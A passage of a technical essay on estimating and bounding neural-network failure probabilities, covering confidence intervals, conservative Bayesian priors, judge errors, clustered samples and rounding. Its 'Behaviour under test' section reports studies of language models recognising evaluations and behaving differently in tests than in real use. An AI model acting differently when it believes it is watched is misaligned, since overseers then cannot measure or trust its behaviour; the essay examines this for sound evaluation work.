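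This guarantee is approximate because it relies on a large-sample limit and an estimate of a. The formula also seems to be wrong as printed. Near the minimum, the ratio (Y₁ − minimum) / (Y₂ − minimum), raised to the power a, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which gives an exponent of −1/a instead of −a. The two agree only when a is 1. For a neuron whose input is a linear function of five network inputs, a is typically 5. The printed formula's margin would then reach the true minimum about 78% of the time instead of the intended 99%.

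### Comparing two networks

Overlapping intervals leave a comparison between two networks undecided. *Robustness Margin* (Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, 2025) compares networks by the size of the image changes they can withstand. For each correctly classified image, a verifier finds the critical size, which is the largest change that provably cannot alter the network's answer. The robustness margin is the value that a chosen share of the critical sizes, such as 5%, fall below.

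The analyst can compute a confidence interval for the margin without assuming anything about how the critical sizes are distributed. In a sample of n images, the number of critical sizes below the true margin follows a binomial distribution with probability 5%. The analyst sorts the sizes and uses this binomial distribution to choose two of them as the ends of the interval. With 100 images, the 95% interval runs from the second smallest size to the eleventh smallest.

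Small samples cannot support such an interval. By Wilks's argument, the smallest of n sizes is a lower limit for the margin with confidence 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which does not reach 97.5% until n is 72. The paper's formula still returns an interval for smaller samples, but with 20 images that interval runs from the smallest size to the fourth smallest and contains the true margin only 63% of the time. This probably explains why, with fewer than 20 images, the method tended to rate one of two equally robust networks as more robust.

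The other method assumes that the critical sizes follow a log-normal distribution. In tests on three classifiers of handwritten digits, it needed about 100 images to reliably identify the more robust of two networks, while the method without that assumption needed at least 200.

Both methods were much more likely to produce overlapping intervals than to pick the wrong network. Requiring the intervals not to overlap is a strict test, because two 95% intervals of equal width separate only when the estimates differ by about 2.8 standard errors of the difference. A 95% interval for the difference excludes zero at about 2.0 standard errors. Overlap is therefore not evidence that two networks are equally robust, and an interval for the difference could settle some comparisons with fewer images.

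Kielhöfer and colleagues recommend adding images and recomputing the intervals until they no longer overlap. With ordinary intervals, repeated checks can make one of two equally robust networks appear more robust. The experiments examined each sample size separately, so they do not measure how often this would happen. Confidence sequences for the two margins would make the procedure valid.

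## Intervals that use prior knowledge

A credible interval combines the test results with a prior belief about p. The usual way to compute one expresses that belief as a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1) (1 − p)^(b − 1). The probability of x failures in n draws is proportional to p^x (1 − p)^(n − x). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two, and the product is another Beta distribution:

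Beta(a + x, b + n − x).

The 95% credible interval runs from the 2.5% quantile of this updated distribution, called the posterior, to its 97.5% quantile.

A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior therefore has the same effect as *a* extra failures and *b* extra passes. For example, the network from the first section whose ten earlier versions failed on about 2% of inputs might fail on 10 of 1,000 draws. If the engineer gives the earlier versions the weight of 1,000 draws, the prior is Beta(20, 980) and the posterior is Beta(30, 1970). The credible interval runs from about 0.010 to 0.021, compared with 0.005 to 0.018 for the confidence interval.

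Given the prior and the data, the failure probability p lies in a 95% credible interval with probability 95%. A confidence interval does not support this claim. However, the 95% is unreasonable if the prior is unreasonable, and the procedure is not guaranteed to capture p in 95% of repetitions for every value of p.

The same calculation can compare two versions of a system. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, computes a posterior for each version's pass rate. From these it obtains the probability that the pass rate has dropped from the old version to the new by more than a chosen margin.

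### A clean test under two standard priors

An engineer with no prior knowledge of p often chooses the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats all values of p alike, or the Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), which puts more weight near 0 and 1. With 26 failures in 1,000 draws, the choice hardly matters. The 95% interval is 0.018 to 0.038 with the uniform prior and 0.017 to 0.037 with the Jeffreys prior.

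With no failures in 1,000 draws, the 95% upper limit is about 0.0030 under the uniform prior and about 0.0019 under the Jeffreys prior. The uniform-prior limit is almost identical to the ordinary upper confidence bound. The Jeffreys limit is lower because the Jeffreys prior assigns a 2% probability to p being below 0.001, compared with 0.1% for the uniform prior, and neither probability is based on evidence about the network.

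The Jeffreys limit would also be a poor confidence bound here. If p is 0.002, a test of 1,000 draws has no failures 13.5% of the time, and the limit is then below p.

### What testing alone cannot show

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

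They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and used a prior meant to represent ignorance of that rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance of surviving for the same length of time again is therefore one half. An assessor who wants even odds that a system will survive another 10⁹ hours has to observe 10⁹ hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years. For a network tested on separate inputs, the uniform prior gives nearly the same formula. After n draws without a failure, the probability that the next m draws also have no failures is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

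Better statistical methods cannot close this gap, because there is too little evidence. A strong prior can, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on the prior. In one of their examples, an assessor who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is 10⁶ hours after only 10³ hours of testing essentially has to believe in that median before testing starts.

Littlewood and Strigini therefore considered what evidence could support such a belief. If the assessor starts from a uniform prior, a development method that succeeded in all n previous projects succeeds in the next with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next project still has a one in twelve chance of failure. Formal proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a description of the system and its environment, which may be inaccurate. Combining such evidence with a long test without failures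 helps, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect a dramatic improvement.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later stood by this conclusion in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what anyone can demonstrate. Faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible. They argued that with so many tests, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator and the judge are trustworthy.

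### Conservative Bayesian inference

Evidence about how a system was built rarely justifies a complete prior distribution, but it might justify a statement such as "I am 90% sure that p is at most 10⁻⁵". Conservative Bayesian inference, which Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed, requires only statements of this kind. Its result is the lowest posterior confidence that any prior consistent with those statements gives.

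Suppose the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that p is at most 10⁻⁵, and the requirement is that p be at most 10⁻⁴. The network then passes n tests without a failure, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The posterior confidence is

G / (G + B),

where G is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over the part of the prior at or below 10⁻⁴, weighted by the prior, and B is the same for the part above 10⁻⁴. The least favourable prior makes G as small and B as large as possible:

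1. The 90% must lie between 0 and 10⁻⁵. A clean test is least probable at the top of that range, so all of the 90% goes to 10⁻⁵.
2. The other 10% may lie anywhere above 10⁻⁵. Any of it at or below 10⁻⁴ would add to G, so it all goes above 10⁻⁴.
3. Above 10⁻⁴, a clean test is most probable at the bottom of the range, so the 10% goes just above 10⁻⁴.

The posterior confidence is therefore at least

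0.9 (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / (0.9 (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.1 (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ).

For n = 10,000, this is 0.814 / (0.814 + 0.037), or about 95.7%. The ordinary upper confidence bound needs about 30,000 clean tests to reach 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence. The number of tests the conservative method needs depends heavily on the initial belief:

| Confidence beforehand that p ≤ 10⁻⁵ | Clean tests for 95% confidence that p ≤ 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
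| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor whose initial confidence is below about 56% needs more tests than the ordinary bound requires. The assessor's 95% confidence also means something different from the ordinary bound's 95%, so even when the assessor needs fewer tests, they do not provide the same guarantee.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies the conservative method to the claim that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who cause about 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. The conservative method requires 69 million if the initial confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%.

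No amount of failure-free testing can support a bound lower than the one the assessor first stated. In the example above, the assessor said nothing about values below 10⁻⁵, so the whole prior might lie at or above 10⁻⁵.

A smooth prior avoids this limit only by adding beliefs that nobody has justified. Salako and Muhammad (2025) measured the effect in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 tests without a failure give a 99% probability that the next 46 runs will also be failure-free. They then replaced the uniform prior with the least favourable prior that matches the uniform prior's probability in each of three ranges of p. Supporting the same claim then required between 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free tests, depending on the ranges.

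The least favourable prior also depends on the claim. The prior derived above is the worst for the claim that p is at most 10⁻⁴, but not for a claim about the next 46 runs, so using it for the latter could give too optimistic an answer.

### After one failure

Under this method, a single failure can reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, however many clean tests follow. This happens if the prior allows p = 0, because the least favourable prior then puts the 90% probability at p = 0. A network with p = 0 never fails, so one failure rules out that whole part of the prior.

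To avoid this, the assessor must argue that p cannot be below some floor. For road deaths, Zhao and colleagues used a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect. With that floor in the example above, one failure raises the required number of tests from 8,300 to about 261,000. With a floor of 10⁻⁷, the number after one failure is about 77,000, compared with about 47,400 for the ordinary bound. A lower floor increases the number of tests needed after a failure because a nearly perfect network would hardly ever fail, so the failure is stronger evidence that the network is bad.

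Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that the kind of failure also affects how much evidence an assessor needs. They considered a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car's planned action and can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In one case, the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. An assessor who knows only that it failed can regain 95% confidence after roughly 10¹⁰ more correct decisions. An assessor who also knows the kind of failure, and has a separate floor for each kind, needs about 10¹³ more.

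The second assessor never regains that confidence if the only floor is on the total failure probability, because the least favourable prior can then give a good monitor zero probability of making the kind of mistake that occurred. Leaving out the failure type makes the result far too optimistic in this case.

### Reusing evidence in new conditions

A developer may want to count tests in one city towards a claim about another. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) adds a second belief to allow this, the assessor's confidence that the new city is no more dangerous than the old one. After 69 million clean miles in the first city, an assessor who is certain of this needs no miles in the second. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million.

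The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that sufficed for the first city, because there the assessor was 90% sure that the cars met the design goal. For the second city, the assessor has only the weaker comparison with the first. Very long driving without failures in the first city can eventually increase the miles needed in the second, because the least favourable explanation is then that the first city is unusually safe.

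Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied the idea to a car tested in winter and then used in summer. The assessor is 80% sure, for each season separately, that the failure probability per driving scenario is at most 10⁻⁴, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor wants to show that the summer probability is at most 10⁻³. They report that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and that adding 200 failure-free summer scenarios gives a guaranteed confidence of about 89.9% that the summer probability is within this limit.

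That confidence seems too high. Consider a prior with these four possibilities:

| Probability | Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 0 | Just above 10⁻³ |
| 10% | Just above 10⁻³ | Just above 10⁻³ |

It satisfies all the stated conditions but gives a posterior confidence of only 84.7%, so the guaranteed confidence cannot be higher. The paper omits the proof, which makes the source of the discrepancy hard to find.

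### Where the initial confidence comes from

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to justify a prior probability such as 90% that a neural network is the good one. In the main example, 10,000 tests without a failure multiply the odds in favour of the good network by about 2.5, whatever the starting odds. An assessor who starts at 90% therefore ends at 95.7%, but if the assessor should have started at 60%, the result should be only 79%.

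*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks et al., 2020) proposes taking the initial statement from formal verification. A verifier proves that the network's answer stays the same within a certain distance of each known input. If those regions cover all but a fraction ε of the input space and inputs are uniformly distributed over it, p is at most ε. The assessor sets the initial confidence below 100% to allow for errors in the verifier and for inputs whose correct answer differs from that of the nearby known input.

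The illustration has only one input dimension. For an image with 784 pixels, a region that lets each pixel vary over a tenth of its range covers 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the input space, so under a uniform distribution, any feasible number of such regions would contain a negligible share of the probability. The earlier section's bounds for small networks cover the whole input region, but the tightest upper bound for an ACAS Xu network was about 0.015, far above 10⁻⁵.

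Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that quantifying the initial confidence is an open challenge. They argue that the problem is not peculiar to their method, because every decision based on a safety argument depends on someone's confidence in its claims, stated or not. This is a fair reply to anyone who would rely on unstated judgement instead, but a weaker one to an engineer who can run 30,000 tests without a failure and so needs no prior.

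A track record could supply the number. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives 90% confidence in a ninth project after eight successes in eight similar ones. But showing by testing alone that each of the eight networks had a p of at most 10⁻⁵ would take about 300,000 tests per network without a failure, or 2.4 million in all, to save about 22,000 tests on the ninth. Relying on a track record makes sense only if those results already exist from normal use and the ninth network is similar to the other eight.

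The case is stronger when a simple safety monitor without machine learning can stop the vehicle if the network fails. Zhao and colleagues consider this the most promising use of their method, because engineers can verify such a monitor by conventional means. The initial confidence then concerns the whole vehicle and depends much less on the neural network.

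## What the interval does not cover

The 95% interval for 3 failures in 10,000 draws, 0.006% to 0.088%, accounts only for random variation in the sample. For it to be valid, the draws must come independently from the input distribution D, the judge must label every output correctly, and the team must settle on the network and the specification beforehand. The computer's arithmetic must also be accurate enough, and the network must behave in use as it did in the test. As earlier sections explained, the guarantee can also fail if the team stops testing when the results look good or searches for rare failures with a method that misses some of them.

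### The input distribution

Let D′ be the distribution of inputs in deployment and p′ the failure probability under it. The total variation distance between D and D′ is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of inputs. The failing inputs are one such set, so

|p′ − p| ≤ TV(D, D′).

For rare failures this bound is crude. With a distance of only 1%, the upper limit in the example rises from 0.088% to 1.088%.

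A density ratio gives a proportional bound. If no input is more than M times as likely under D′ as under D, then

p′ ≤ M p.

With M = 3, the upper limit rises only to 0.26%. The density-ratio and total-variation bounds can be far apart. When the toy network's inputs came from the smaller square instead of the unit square, p rose from 0.02 to 0.08. The density ratio is 4, which gives a bound of 4 × 0.02 = 0.08, exactly the new p, while the total variation distance is 0.75, which gives a bound of 0.02 + 0.75 = 0.77.

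An engineer who knows the ratio for every kind of input can reweight the results. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 test scenes were in daylight, with 1 failure, and 1,000 were at night, with 2. If half of all driving in deployment is at night, the estimate becomes

0.5 × 1/9,000 + 0.5 × 2/1,000 = 0.106%,

three and a half times the original 0.03%. This works only if night scenes in deployment resemble the night scenes in the test.

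In practice nobody can write down the density of real road scenes or of the prompts that people will type, and estimating either bound from data is hard because, as with estimating p, the events that matter are rare. Suppose 0.1% of deployment inputs are of a kind that D never produces, which makes the density ratio infinite. If the network fails on all of them, they add more to p′ than the original upper limit, yet a sample of 1,000 deployment inputs has a 37% chance of containing none of them. An engineer who could collect and label a much larger deployment sample would do better to compute the interval directly from that sample, although the interval may not hold next year if people use the system differently.

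Small changes in the wording of a query can greatly change a language model's failure probability, as with the paraphrased Phi-4 query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* therefore describes an estimate for a single query as a poor proxy for behaviour in deployment.

Hard bounds have the same problem. A proof that p is below 0.0153 for Gaussian inputs does not limit p′ for any other distribution, unless the analyst proves the bound for a whole set of distributions, as Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues do.

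### The judge

Suppose an automated judge flagged the 3 failures, and in a separate test it flagged none of 5,000 outputs that people had labeled harmless. By the rule of three, its false-alarm rate may still be as high as 0.06%. At that rate it would flag about 6 harmless outputs in 10,000, so all 3 flags could be false alarms, and the lower bound on p falls to zero. To bring the upper limit on the false-alarm rate below 0.006%, the lower end of the original interval, the judge would have to flag none of about 48,000 harmless outputs. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) also allows for this uncertainty, using a Beta posterior for the judge's error rates so that zero observed errors don't imply an error rate of zero.

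Since the judge flagged only 3 outputs, a much easier remedy is for someone to read them. The failures the judge missed are harder to find because they are among the 9,997 outputs that nobody has read.

If the judge's error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 corrects for both kinds of mistake. Let s be the share of real failures that the judge flags and f the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. The overall flag rate r is then

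r = s p + f (1 − p), so p = (r − f) / (s − f).

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives this form of the correction for a failure rate. Applying it to both ends of the interval for r gives an interval for p. The new interval's width is the old width divided by s − f, unless an end falls below zero and is set to zero.

| Share of failures flagged (s) | False-alarm rate (f) | 95% interval for p, 3 flags in 10,000 |
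|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.006% to 0.088% |
| 80% | 0 | 0.008% to 0.110% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.012% to 0.175% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.031% to 0.438% |
| 80% | 0.02% | 0 to 0.085% |

A judge could plausibly miss four failures in five. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges of AI agents that handle transactions, uses a value of about 0.2 for s, although it measured that value over types of failure, not individual turns of conversation. If such a judge flags nothing in 10,000 outputs, the upper bound on p is 0.15% instead of 0.03%. If nobody has measured s, there is no upper bound, because a judge that never flags anything would give the same result.

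Usually s and f are themselves estimates, from a calibration set that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add the resulting uncertainty to the interval. Rewritten for a failure rate, their variance for the corrected estimate is

[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²,

where n is the number of test outputs, m₀ the number of acceptable outputs in the calibration set and m₁ the number of failures in it. When p is small, the factor p² makes the last term negligible, while the false-alarm term counts in full. If most flags are false alarms, f is close to r, and 5,000 checked outputs add twice as much variance as the 10,000 test outputs do.

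Their interval also adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, as Agresti and Coull's does. Suppose the judge in the example also flagged 50 out of 50 known failures. The interval for p then runs from 0 to about 0.09%. The upper end hardly changes, but because the interval now includes 0, it no longer gives evidence that the network fails at all. The formula relies on the normal approximation, so its coverage for such small counts is uncertain.

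Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with less extreme rates. Their judge recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and the calibration set had 200 examples. The uncorrected interval almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled. The corrected interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time.

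They also asked when the same human labels would be better used to estimate the rate directly. On Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, direct labelling had lower variance than the correction for all seven judges they tried. Using a judge compares even less well when failures are rare. By their formula for a judge with equal false positive and false negative rates, the correction beats direct labelling at p = 0.03% only if the judge mislabels less than about 0.03% of outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when s − f is small, the correction becomes unstable and the interval can widen sharply.

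This assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the calibration set and on the test. A new model may fail in subtler ways than the model whose failures people labelled, and s would then be lower than the calibration suggests.

Hard bounds avoid judging errors when the specification is a formula, such as a limit on a numerical output, but not when a judge decides which of a language model's responses are harmful. Nazeri and colleagues assume the judge is always right, so if it wrongly flags a response the model is likely to give, their proved lower bound can exceed the true probability of harm. Their search lists the responses it counted, so a person can check the few that contribute most to the bound.

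### Dependent samples

Suppose the 10,000 outputs are 100 responses to each of 100 prompts, and the aim is to estimate p over all prompts of that kind. Two responses to the same prompt tend to fail together, because some prompts are more dangerous than others. The within-prompt correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 if every prompt has the same failure probability and 1 if each prompt always fails or never does. With m responses per prompt, the variance of the estimate is larger than for independent draws by a factor known as the design effect,

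1 + (m − 1) ρ.

For m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, this is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The 10,000 responses carry as much information as 10,000 / 10.9, or about 917, independent ones, and the interval should be √10.9 = 3.3 times as wide. With 300 failures, for example, the normal approximation gives 3% ± 0.3 percentage points without correcting for the correlation and 3% ± 1.1 points with the correction.

Drawing more responses per prompt hardly helps, so it is better to add new prompts. As the number of responses per prompt, m, grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of prompts divided by the correlation ρ, which here is 1,000. Angell and colleagues drew 3.13 million responses from 313 harmful queries, which is enough to estimate the risk of each query. But for a claim about harmful queries in general, if the correlation were 0.1, those responses would be equivalent to only about 3,130 independent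 ones.

Clustered standard errors make the correction without a separate estimate of ρ. If F_ij is 1 when response j to prompt i fails and 0 otherwise, the clustered standard error is

(1/n) √( Σᵢ ( Σⱼ (F_ij − p̂) )² ).

The formula sums the deviations within each prompt and then squares the sum. If a prompt's failures cluster, that sum is large, whereas independent deviations would mostly cancel. When every prompt has the same number of responses, this method is nearly the same as computing one failure rate per prompt and treating the 100 rates as the data.

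Alternatively, the analyst can use bootstrapping, which means resampling whole clusters at random many times to see how much the result varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines this with the judge correction. Its procedure resamples 82 scientific papers 10,000 times, redraws the judge's two accuracy rates each time to reflect their uncertainty, and takes the middle 95% of the corrected results.

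Neither method is much use when failures are very rare. If none of the 10,000 responses fails, the clustered standard error is zero, and the data contain no information about ρ. Assuming ρ = 0.1 suggests an upper bound of roughly 3/917, or 0.33%. Without any assumption about ρ, the bound is 3.0%, the same as for 100 single responses, because 3% of prompts might fail every time and the test might have included none of them. Treating the responses as independent would give 0.03%, a hundredth of the bound that assumes nothing about ρ.

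The same problem affects video frames from one drive or several photographs of one patient. It doesn't affect hard bounds, because they use no samples.

### Choosing after seeing the results

Suppose a developer trains 20 networks, each with a failure probability of 0.1%, and tests each on 2,995 fresh inputs. A test with no failures gives a 95% upper bound just under 0.1%, which is too low. Each network has a 5% chance of passing without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the developer reports only the best network, the reported bound is therefore too low most of the time.

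The Bonferroni correction restores the guarantee. With α = 0.05/20, a test of 2,995 draws with no failures supports a bound of 0.2%. The developer can instead pick the best network and then test it on 2,995 new draws, which supports a bound of 0.1% if the network fails on none of them. New draws are usually the better choice, because the correction requires a count of everything the developer tried, and developers rarely keep one.

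Changing the specification or the prompts has the same effect. A team that decides its 3 failures in 10,000 came from unrealistic prompts can delete them and lower the upper limit from 0.088% to 0.037%. The team may be right about the prompts, but it probably would not have looked for unrealistic prompts among the passes, and it might have found a reason to delete 3 different failures too. A written rule for excluding prompts, fixed before the test, prevents this. Retraining the network on its 3 failures and rerunning the same 10,000 inputs is worse, because a clean result then shows little more than that the training worked on those 3.

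Selection can also push the estimate up. Red teams search for prompts that make a model misbehave and collect the ones that succeed. The failure rate on such a collection is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't estimate p for ordinary users.

The proof of a hard bound on a network's failure probability does not depend on chance, so the bound stays valid even if the developer picks the network with the lowest bound out of a thousand. But a team can still choose an easy specification after seeing which ones the tool can prove, so a valid proof may concern a requirement that nobody cares about.

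### Rounding and random numbers

Proofs about neural networks normally treat them as exact functions of real numbers, but computers typically run them with about seven significant digits. An output limit that should be slightly below zero can therefore come out slightly above it, so a tool may mark a cell as safe although it contains failures. Boetius and colleagues say that their method does not yet handle rounding.

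Rounding usually changes p only slightly. If it shifts each output by at most δ, it can change p by no more than the probability that the output lies within δ of the limit. For the toy network with p = 0.02 and δ = 10⁻⁷, a fraction of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the inputs have outputs on the safe side within δ of the limit. An error of that size doesn't matter for a threshold of 1%, but it would for a threshold of 10⁻⁹.

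Rounding also affects the final sum. If a tool computes its upper bound as one minus the total probability of the safe cells, each addition near 1 can be off by about 10⁻¹⁶ even in double precision. A million additions could be off by 10⁻¹⁰ in the worst case, which is 100 times a p of 10⁻¹². Adding up the probabilities of the failing and undecided cells instead keeps the numbers small, which keeps the rounding errors small too.

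A tool can stay sound by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, though this makes it slower and the bounds slightly wider. That proves the result for the exact function, but the deployed network also rounds, and different chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get different last digits. To cover the deployed network, the engineer needs a proved limit δ on its rounding error and must verify a specification stricter by δ.

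Rounding causes a subtler problem for randomised smoothing. The certificate holds for every possible classifier because Gaussian noise makes it impossible to tell for certain which of two nearby images a noisy copy came from. Rounding the noise can make this possible. For example, take a computer that keeps three significant digits and a pixel that is either 0 or 1. Adding noise to a pixel of 0 can give 0.00123. A pixel of 1 would need noise of −0.99877 to reach that value, but the computer stores this noise as −0.999, so the sum is 0.001. A classifier could therefore use the last digits to distinguish the two images and classify them differently, even though the certificate rules this out. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a classifier, but an attacker could build one. The remedy is to draw the noise from a discrete distribution on the same grid as the pixel values and prove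 the radius for that distribution.

The interval also does not cover flaws in the random numbers. The Box-Muller method, a common way of turning uniform random numbers into Gaussian noise, never gives a value more than about 6.7 standard deviations from the mean when the uniform numbers have 32 bits. True Gaussian noise exceeds that about 3 times in 100 billion, so the omission matters only for extremely rare failures. A far more damaging mistake is to start several machines from the same seed, the number that determines the whole random sequence. If ten machines each generate 1,000 inputs from the same seed, they all produce the same inputs, and the effective sample size is 1,000 instead of 10,000. Recording the seeds makes this easy to check.

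### Behaviour under test

A language model can often tell from its input that someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't show that the model acted differently as a result, but if a model does, the test measures its failure probability in tests, which may differ from its failure probability in use.

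A network's failure rate in a test can be higher or lower than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in comparable situations from real use. The test examined whether an agent respects warnings it encounters during a task. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested.

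The reason seems to be what the models thought the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, and so treated the warning as a trick, it succeeded 22.8% of the time. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling the agent it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose shifted the results strongly in opposite directions. They matched test cases to real ones only approximately and tested only six models.

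More samples cannot fix this, because they narrow the interval around the success rate in testing, which makes it more certain to miss the different rate in use. At that study's overall success rate of 46.1%, the interval is about ±3.1 percentage points with 1,000 independent test runs and about ±0.3 with 100,000. Neither interval includes a true rate in use that is 10.2 points away.

Evaluators could count only the runs in which the model did not consider that it was being tested, but this would weaken the bound. If 4% of runs qualify, a test of 10,000 leaves about 400, and finding no failures among them supports an upper bound of 0.75% instead of 0.03%. Even this bound assumes that those 400 runs resemble real use and that a model which doesn't mention a test has not noticed one. The second assumption is doubtful. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema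 (2026) describes how Anthropic looked for awareness of being tested in the model's internal activity as well as in its words. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge model connected this awareness to a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing on whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much, so readers cannot tell which end of the interval to move.

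An engineer can correct for the gap between the test and real use by measuring it, but this takes a sample from real use, and with that sample the engineer can estimate the failure probability in use without the test. Using the gap from earlier models is risky when six models differ by up to 27 points. The test is still somewhat useful for ranking models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use.

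OpenAI points out that data from real use also have limits, because monitors can miss misbehaviour, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and its researchers do different work from its customers. When a safeguard blocks an action, the data don't show what the model would have done next.

More realistic tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. AISI built a simulated coding environment in which models much less often considered that they might be in a test. It also ran tasks from its staff's real work in the simulation, to separate clues in the task from clues in the surroundings. OpenAI starts from real conversations and simulates the responses of the software tools, but inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal the simulation. It adds that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

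A hard bound for a language model can have the same defect. The weights are the same in testing and in use, so the model can behave differently only if its inputs differ. A proof about a prompt that looks like a test is therefore correct for that prompt but may not apply to the prompts that real users write. For a small collision-avoidance network with five numerical inputs, a proof can avoid this defect by covering the whole input region, which contains every input the network could receive in testing or in use. The failure probability still depends on how often each input occurs.

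## Reporting the width beside the estimate

A safety analysis usually ends in a claim about whether the network meets its requirement, and each such claim rests on one end of the interval. "Safe enough" rests on the upper bound and "unsafe" on the lower one, so two reports with the same estimate can call for different decisions:

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures and tests | 3 in 10,000 | 30 in 100,000 |
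| Point estimate | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 95% lower confidence bound | 0.008% | 0.022% |
| 95% upper confidence bound | 0.078% | 0.041% |
| Verdict if the threshold is 0.05% | Undecided | Safe enough |
| Verdict if the threshold is 0.02% | Undecided | Unsafe |

At a threshold of 0.05%, report B supports deploying the network, while report A supports only more testing. If a developer publishes only "0.03%", readers cannot tell which of the two situations they are in.

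Each bound in the table has 95% confidence by itself, so the range between them is only a 90% confidence interval for p. That is still enough to judge the network against a single threshold with at most a 5% chance of a false verdict, because only one mistake is possible for any given p. If p is above the threshold, the mistake is to call the network safe enough, and otherwise it is to call it unsafe.

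### When the threshold is inside the interval

Someone still has to choose what to do after an undecided test, as Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI systems that double the pace of its own research. The threshold concerns a growth rate rather than a failure probability, but the same rule applies. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the recent growth in the models' benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

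Anthropic nevertheless stated that it did not believe its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, doubled the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that nobody can say this with confidence, and quotes a similar estimate of 1.88 with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28. The objection is right because the interval includes 2. But the factor may also be below 2, so thezvi's conclusion that Anthropic must treat the model as over the threshold needs a rule for undecided cases. Anthropic announced a day after the release that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

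A team can avoid this kind of dispute by setting the rule before the test. For a safety requirement, the natural choice is to treat "undecided" as "not yet met".

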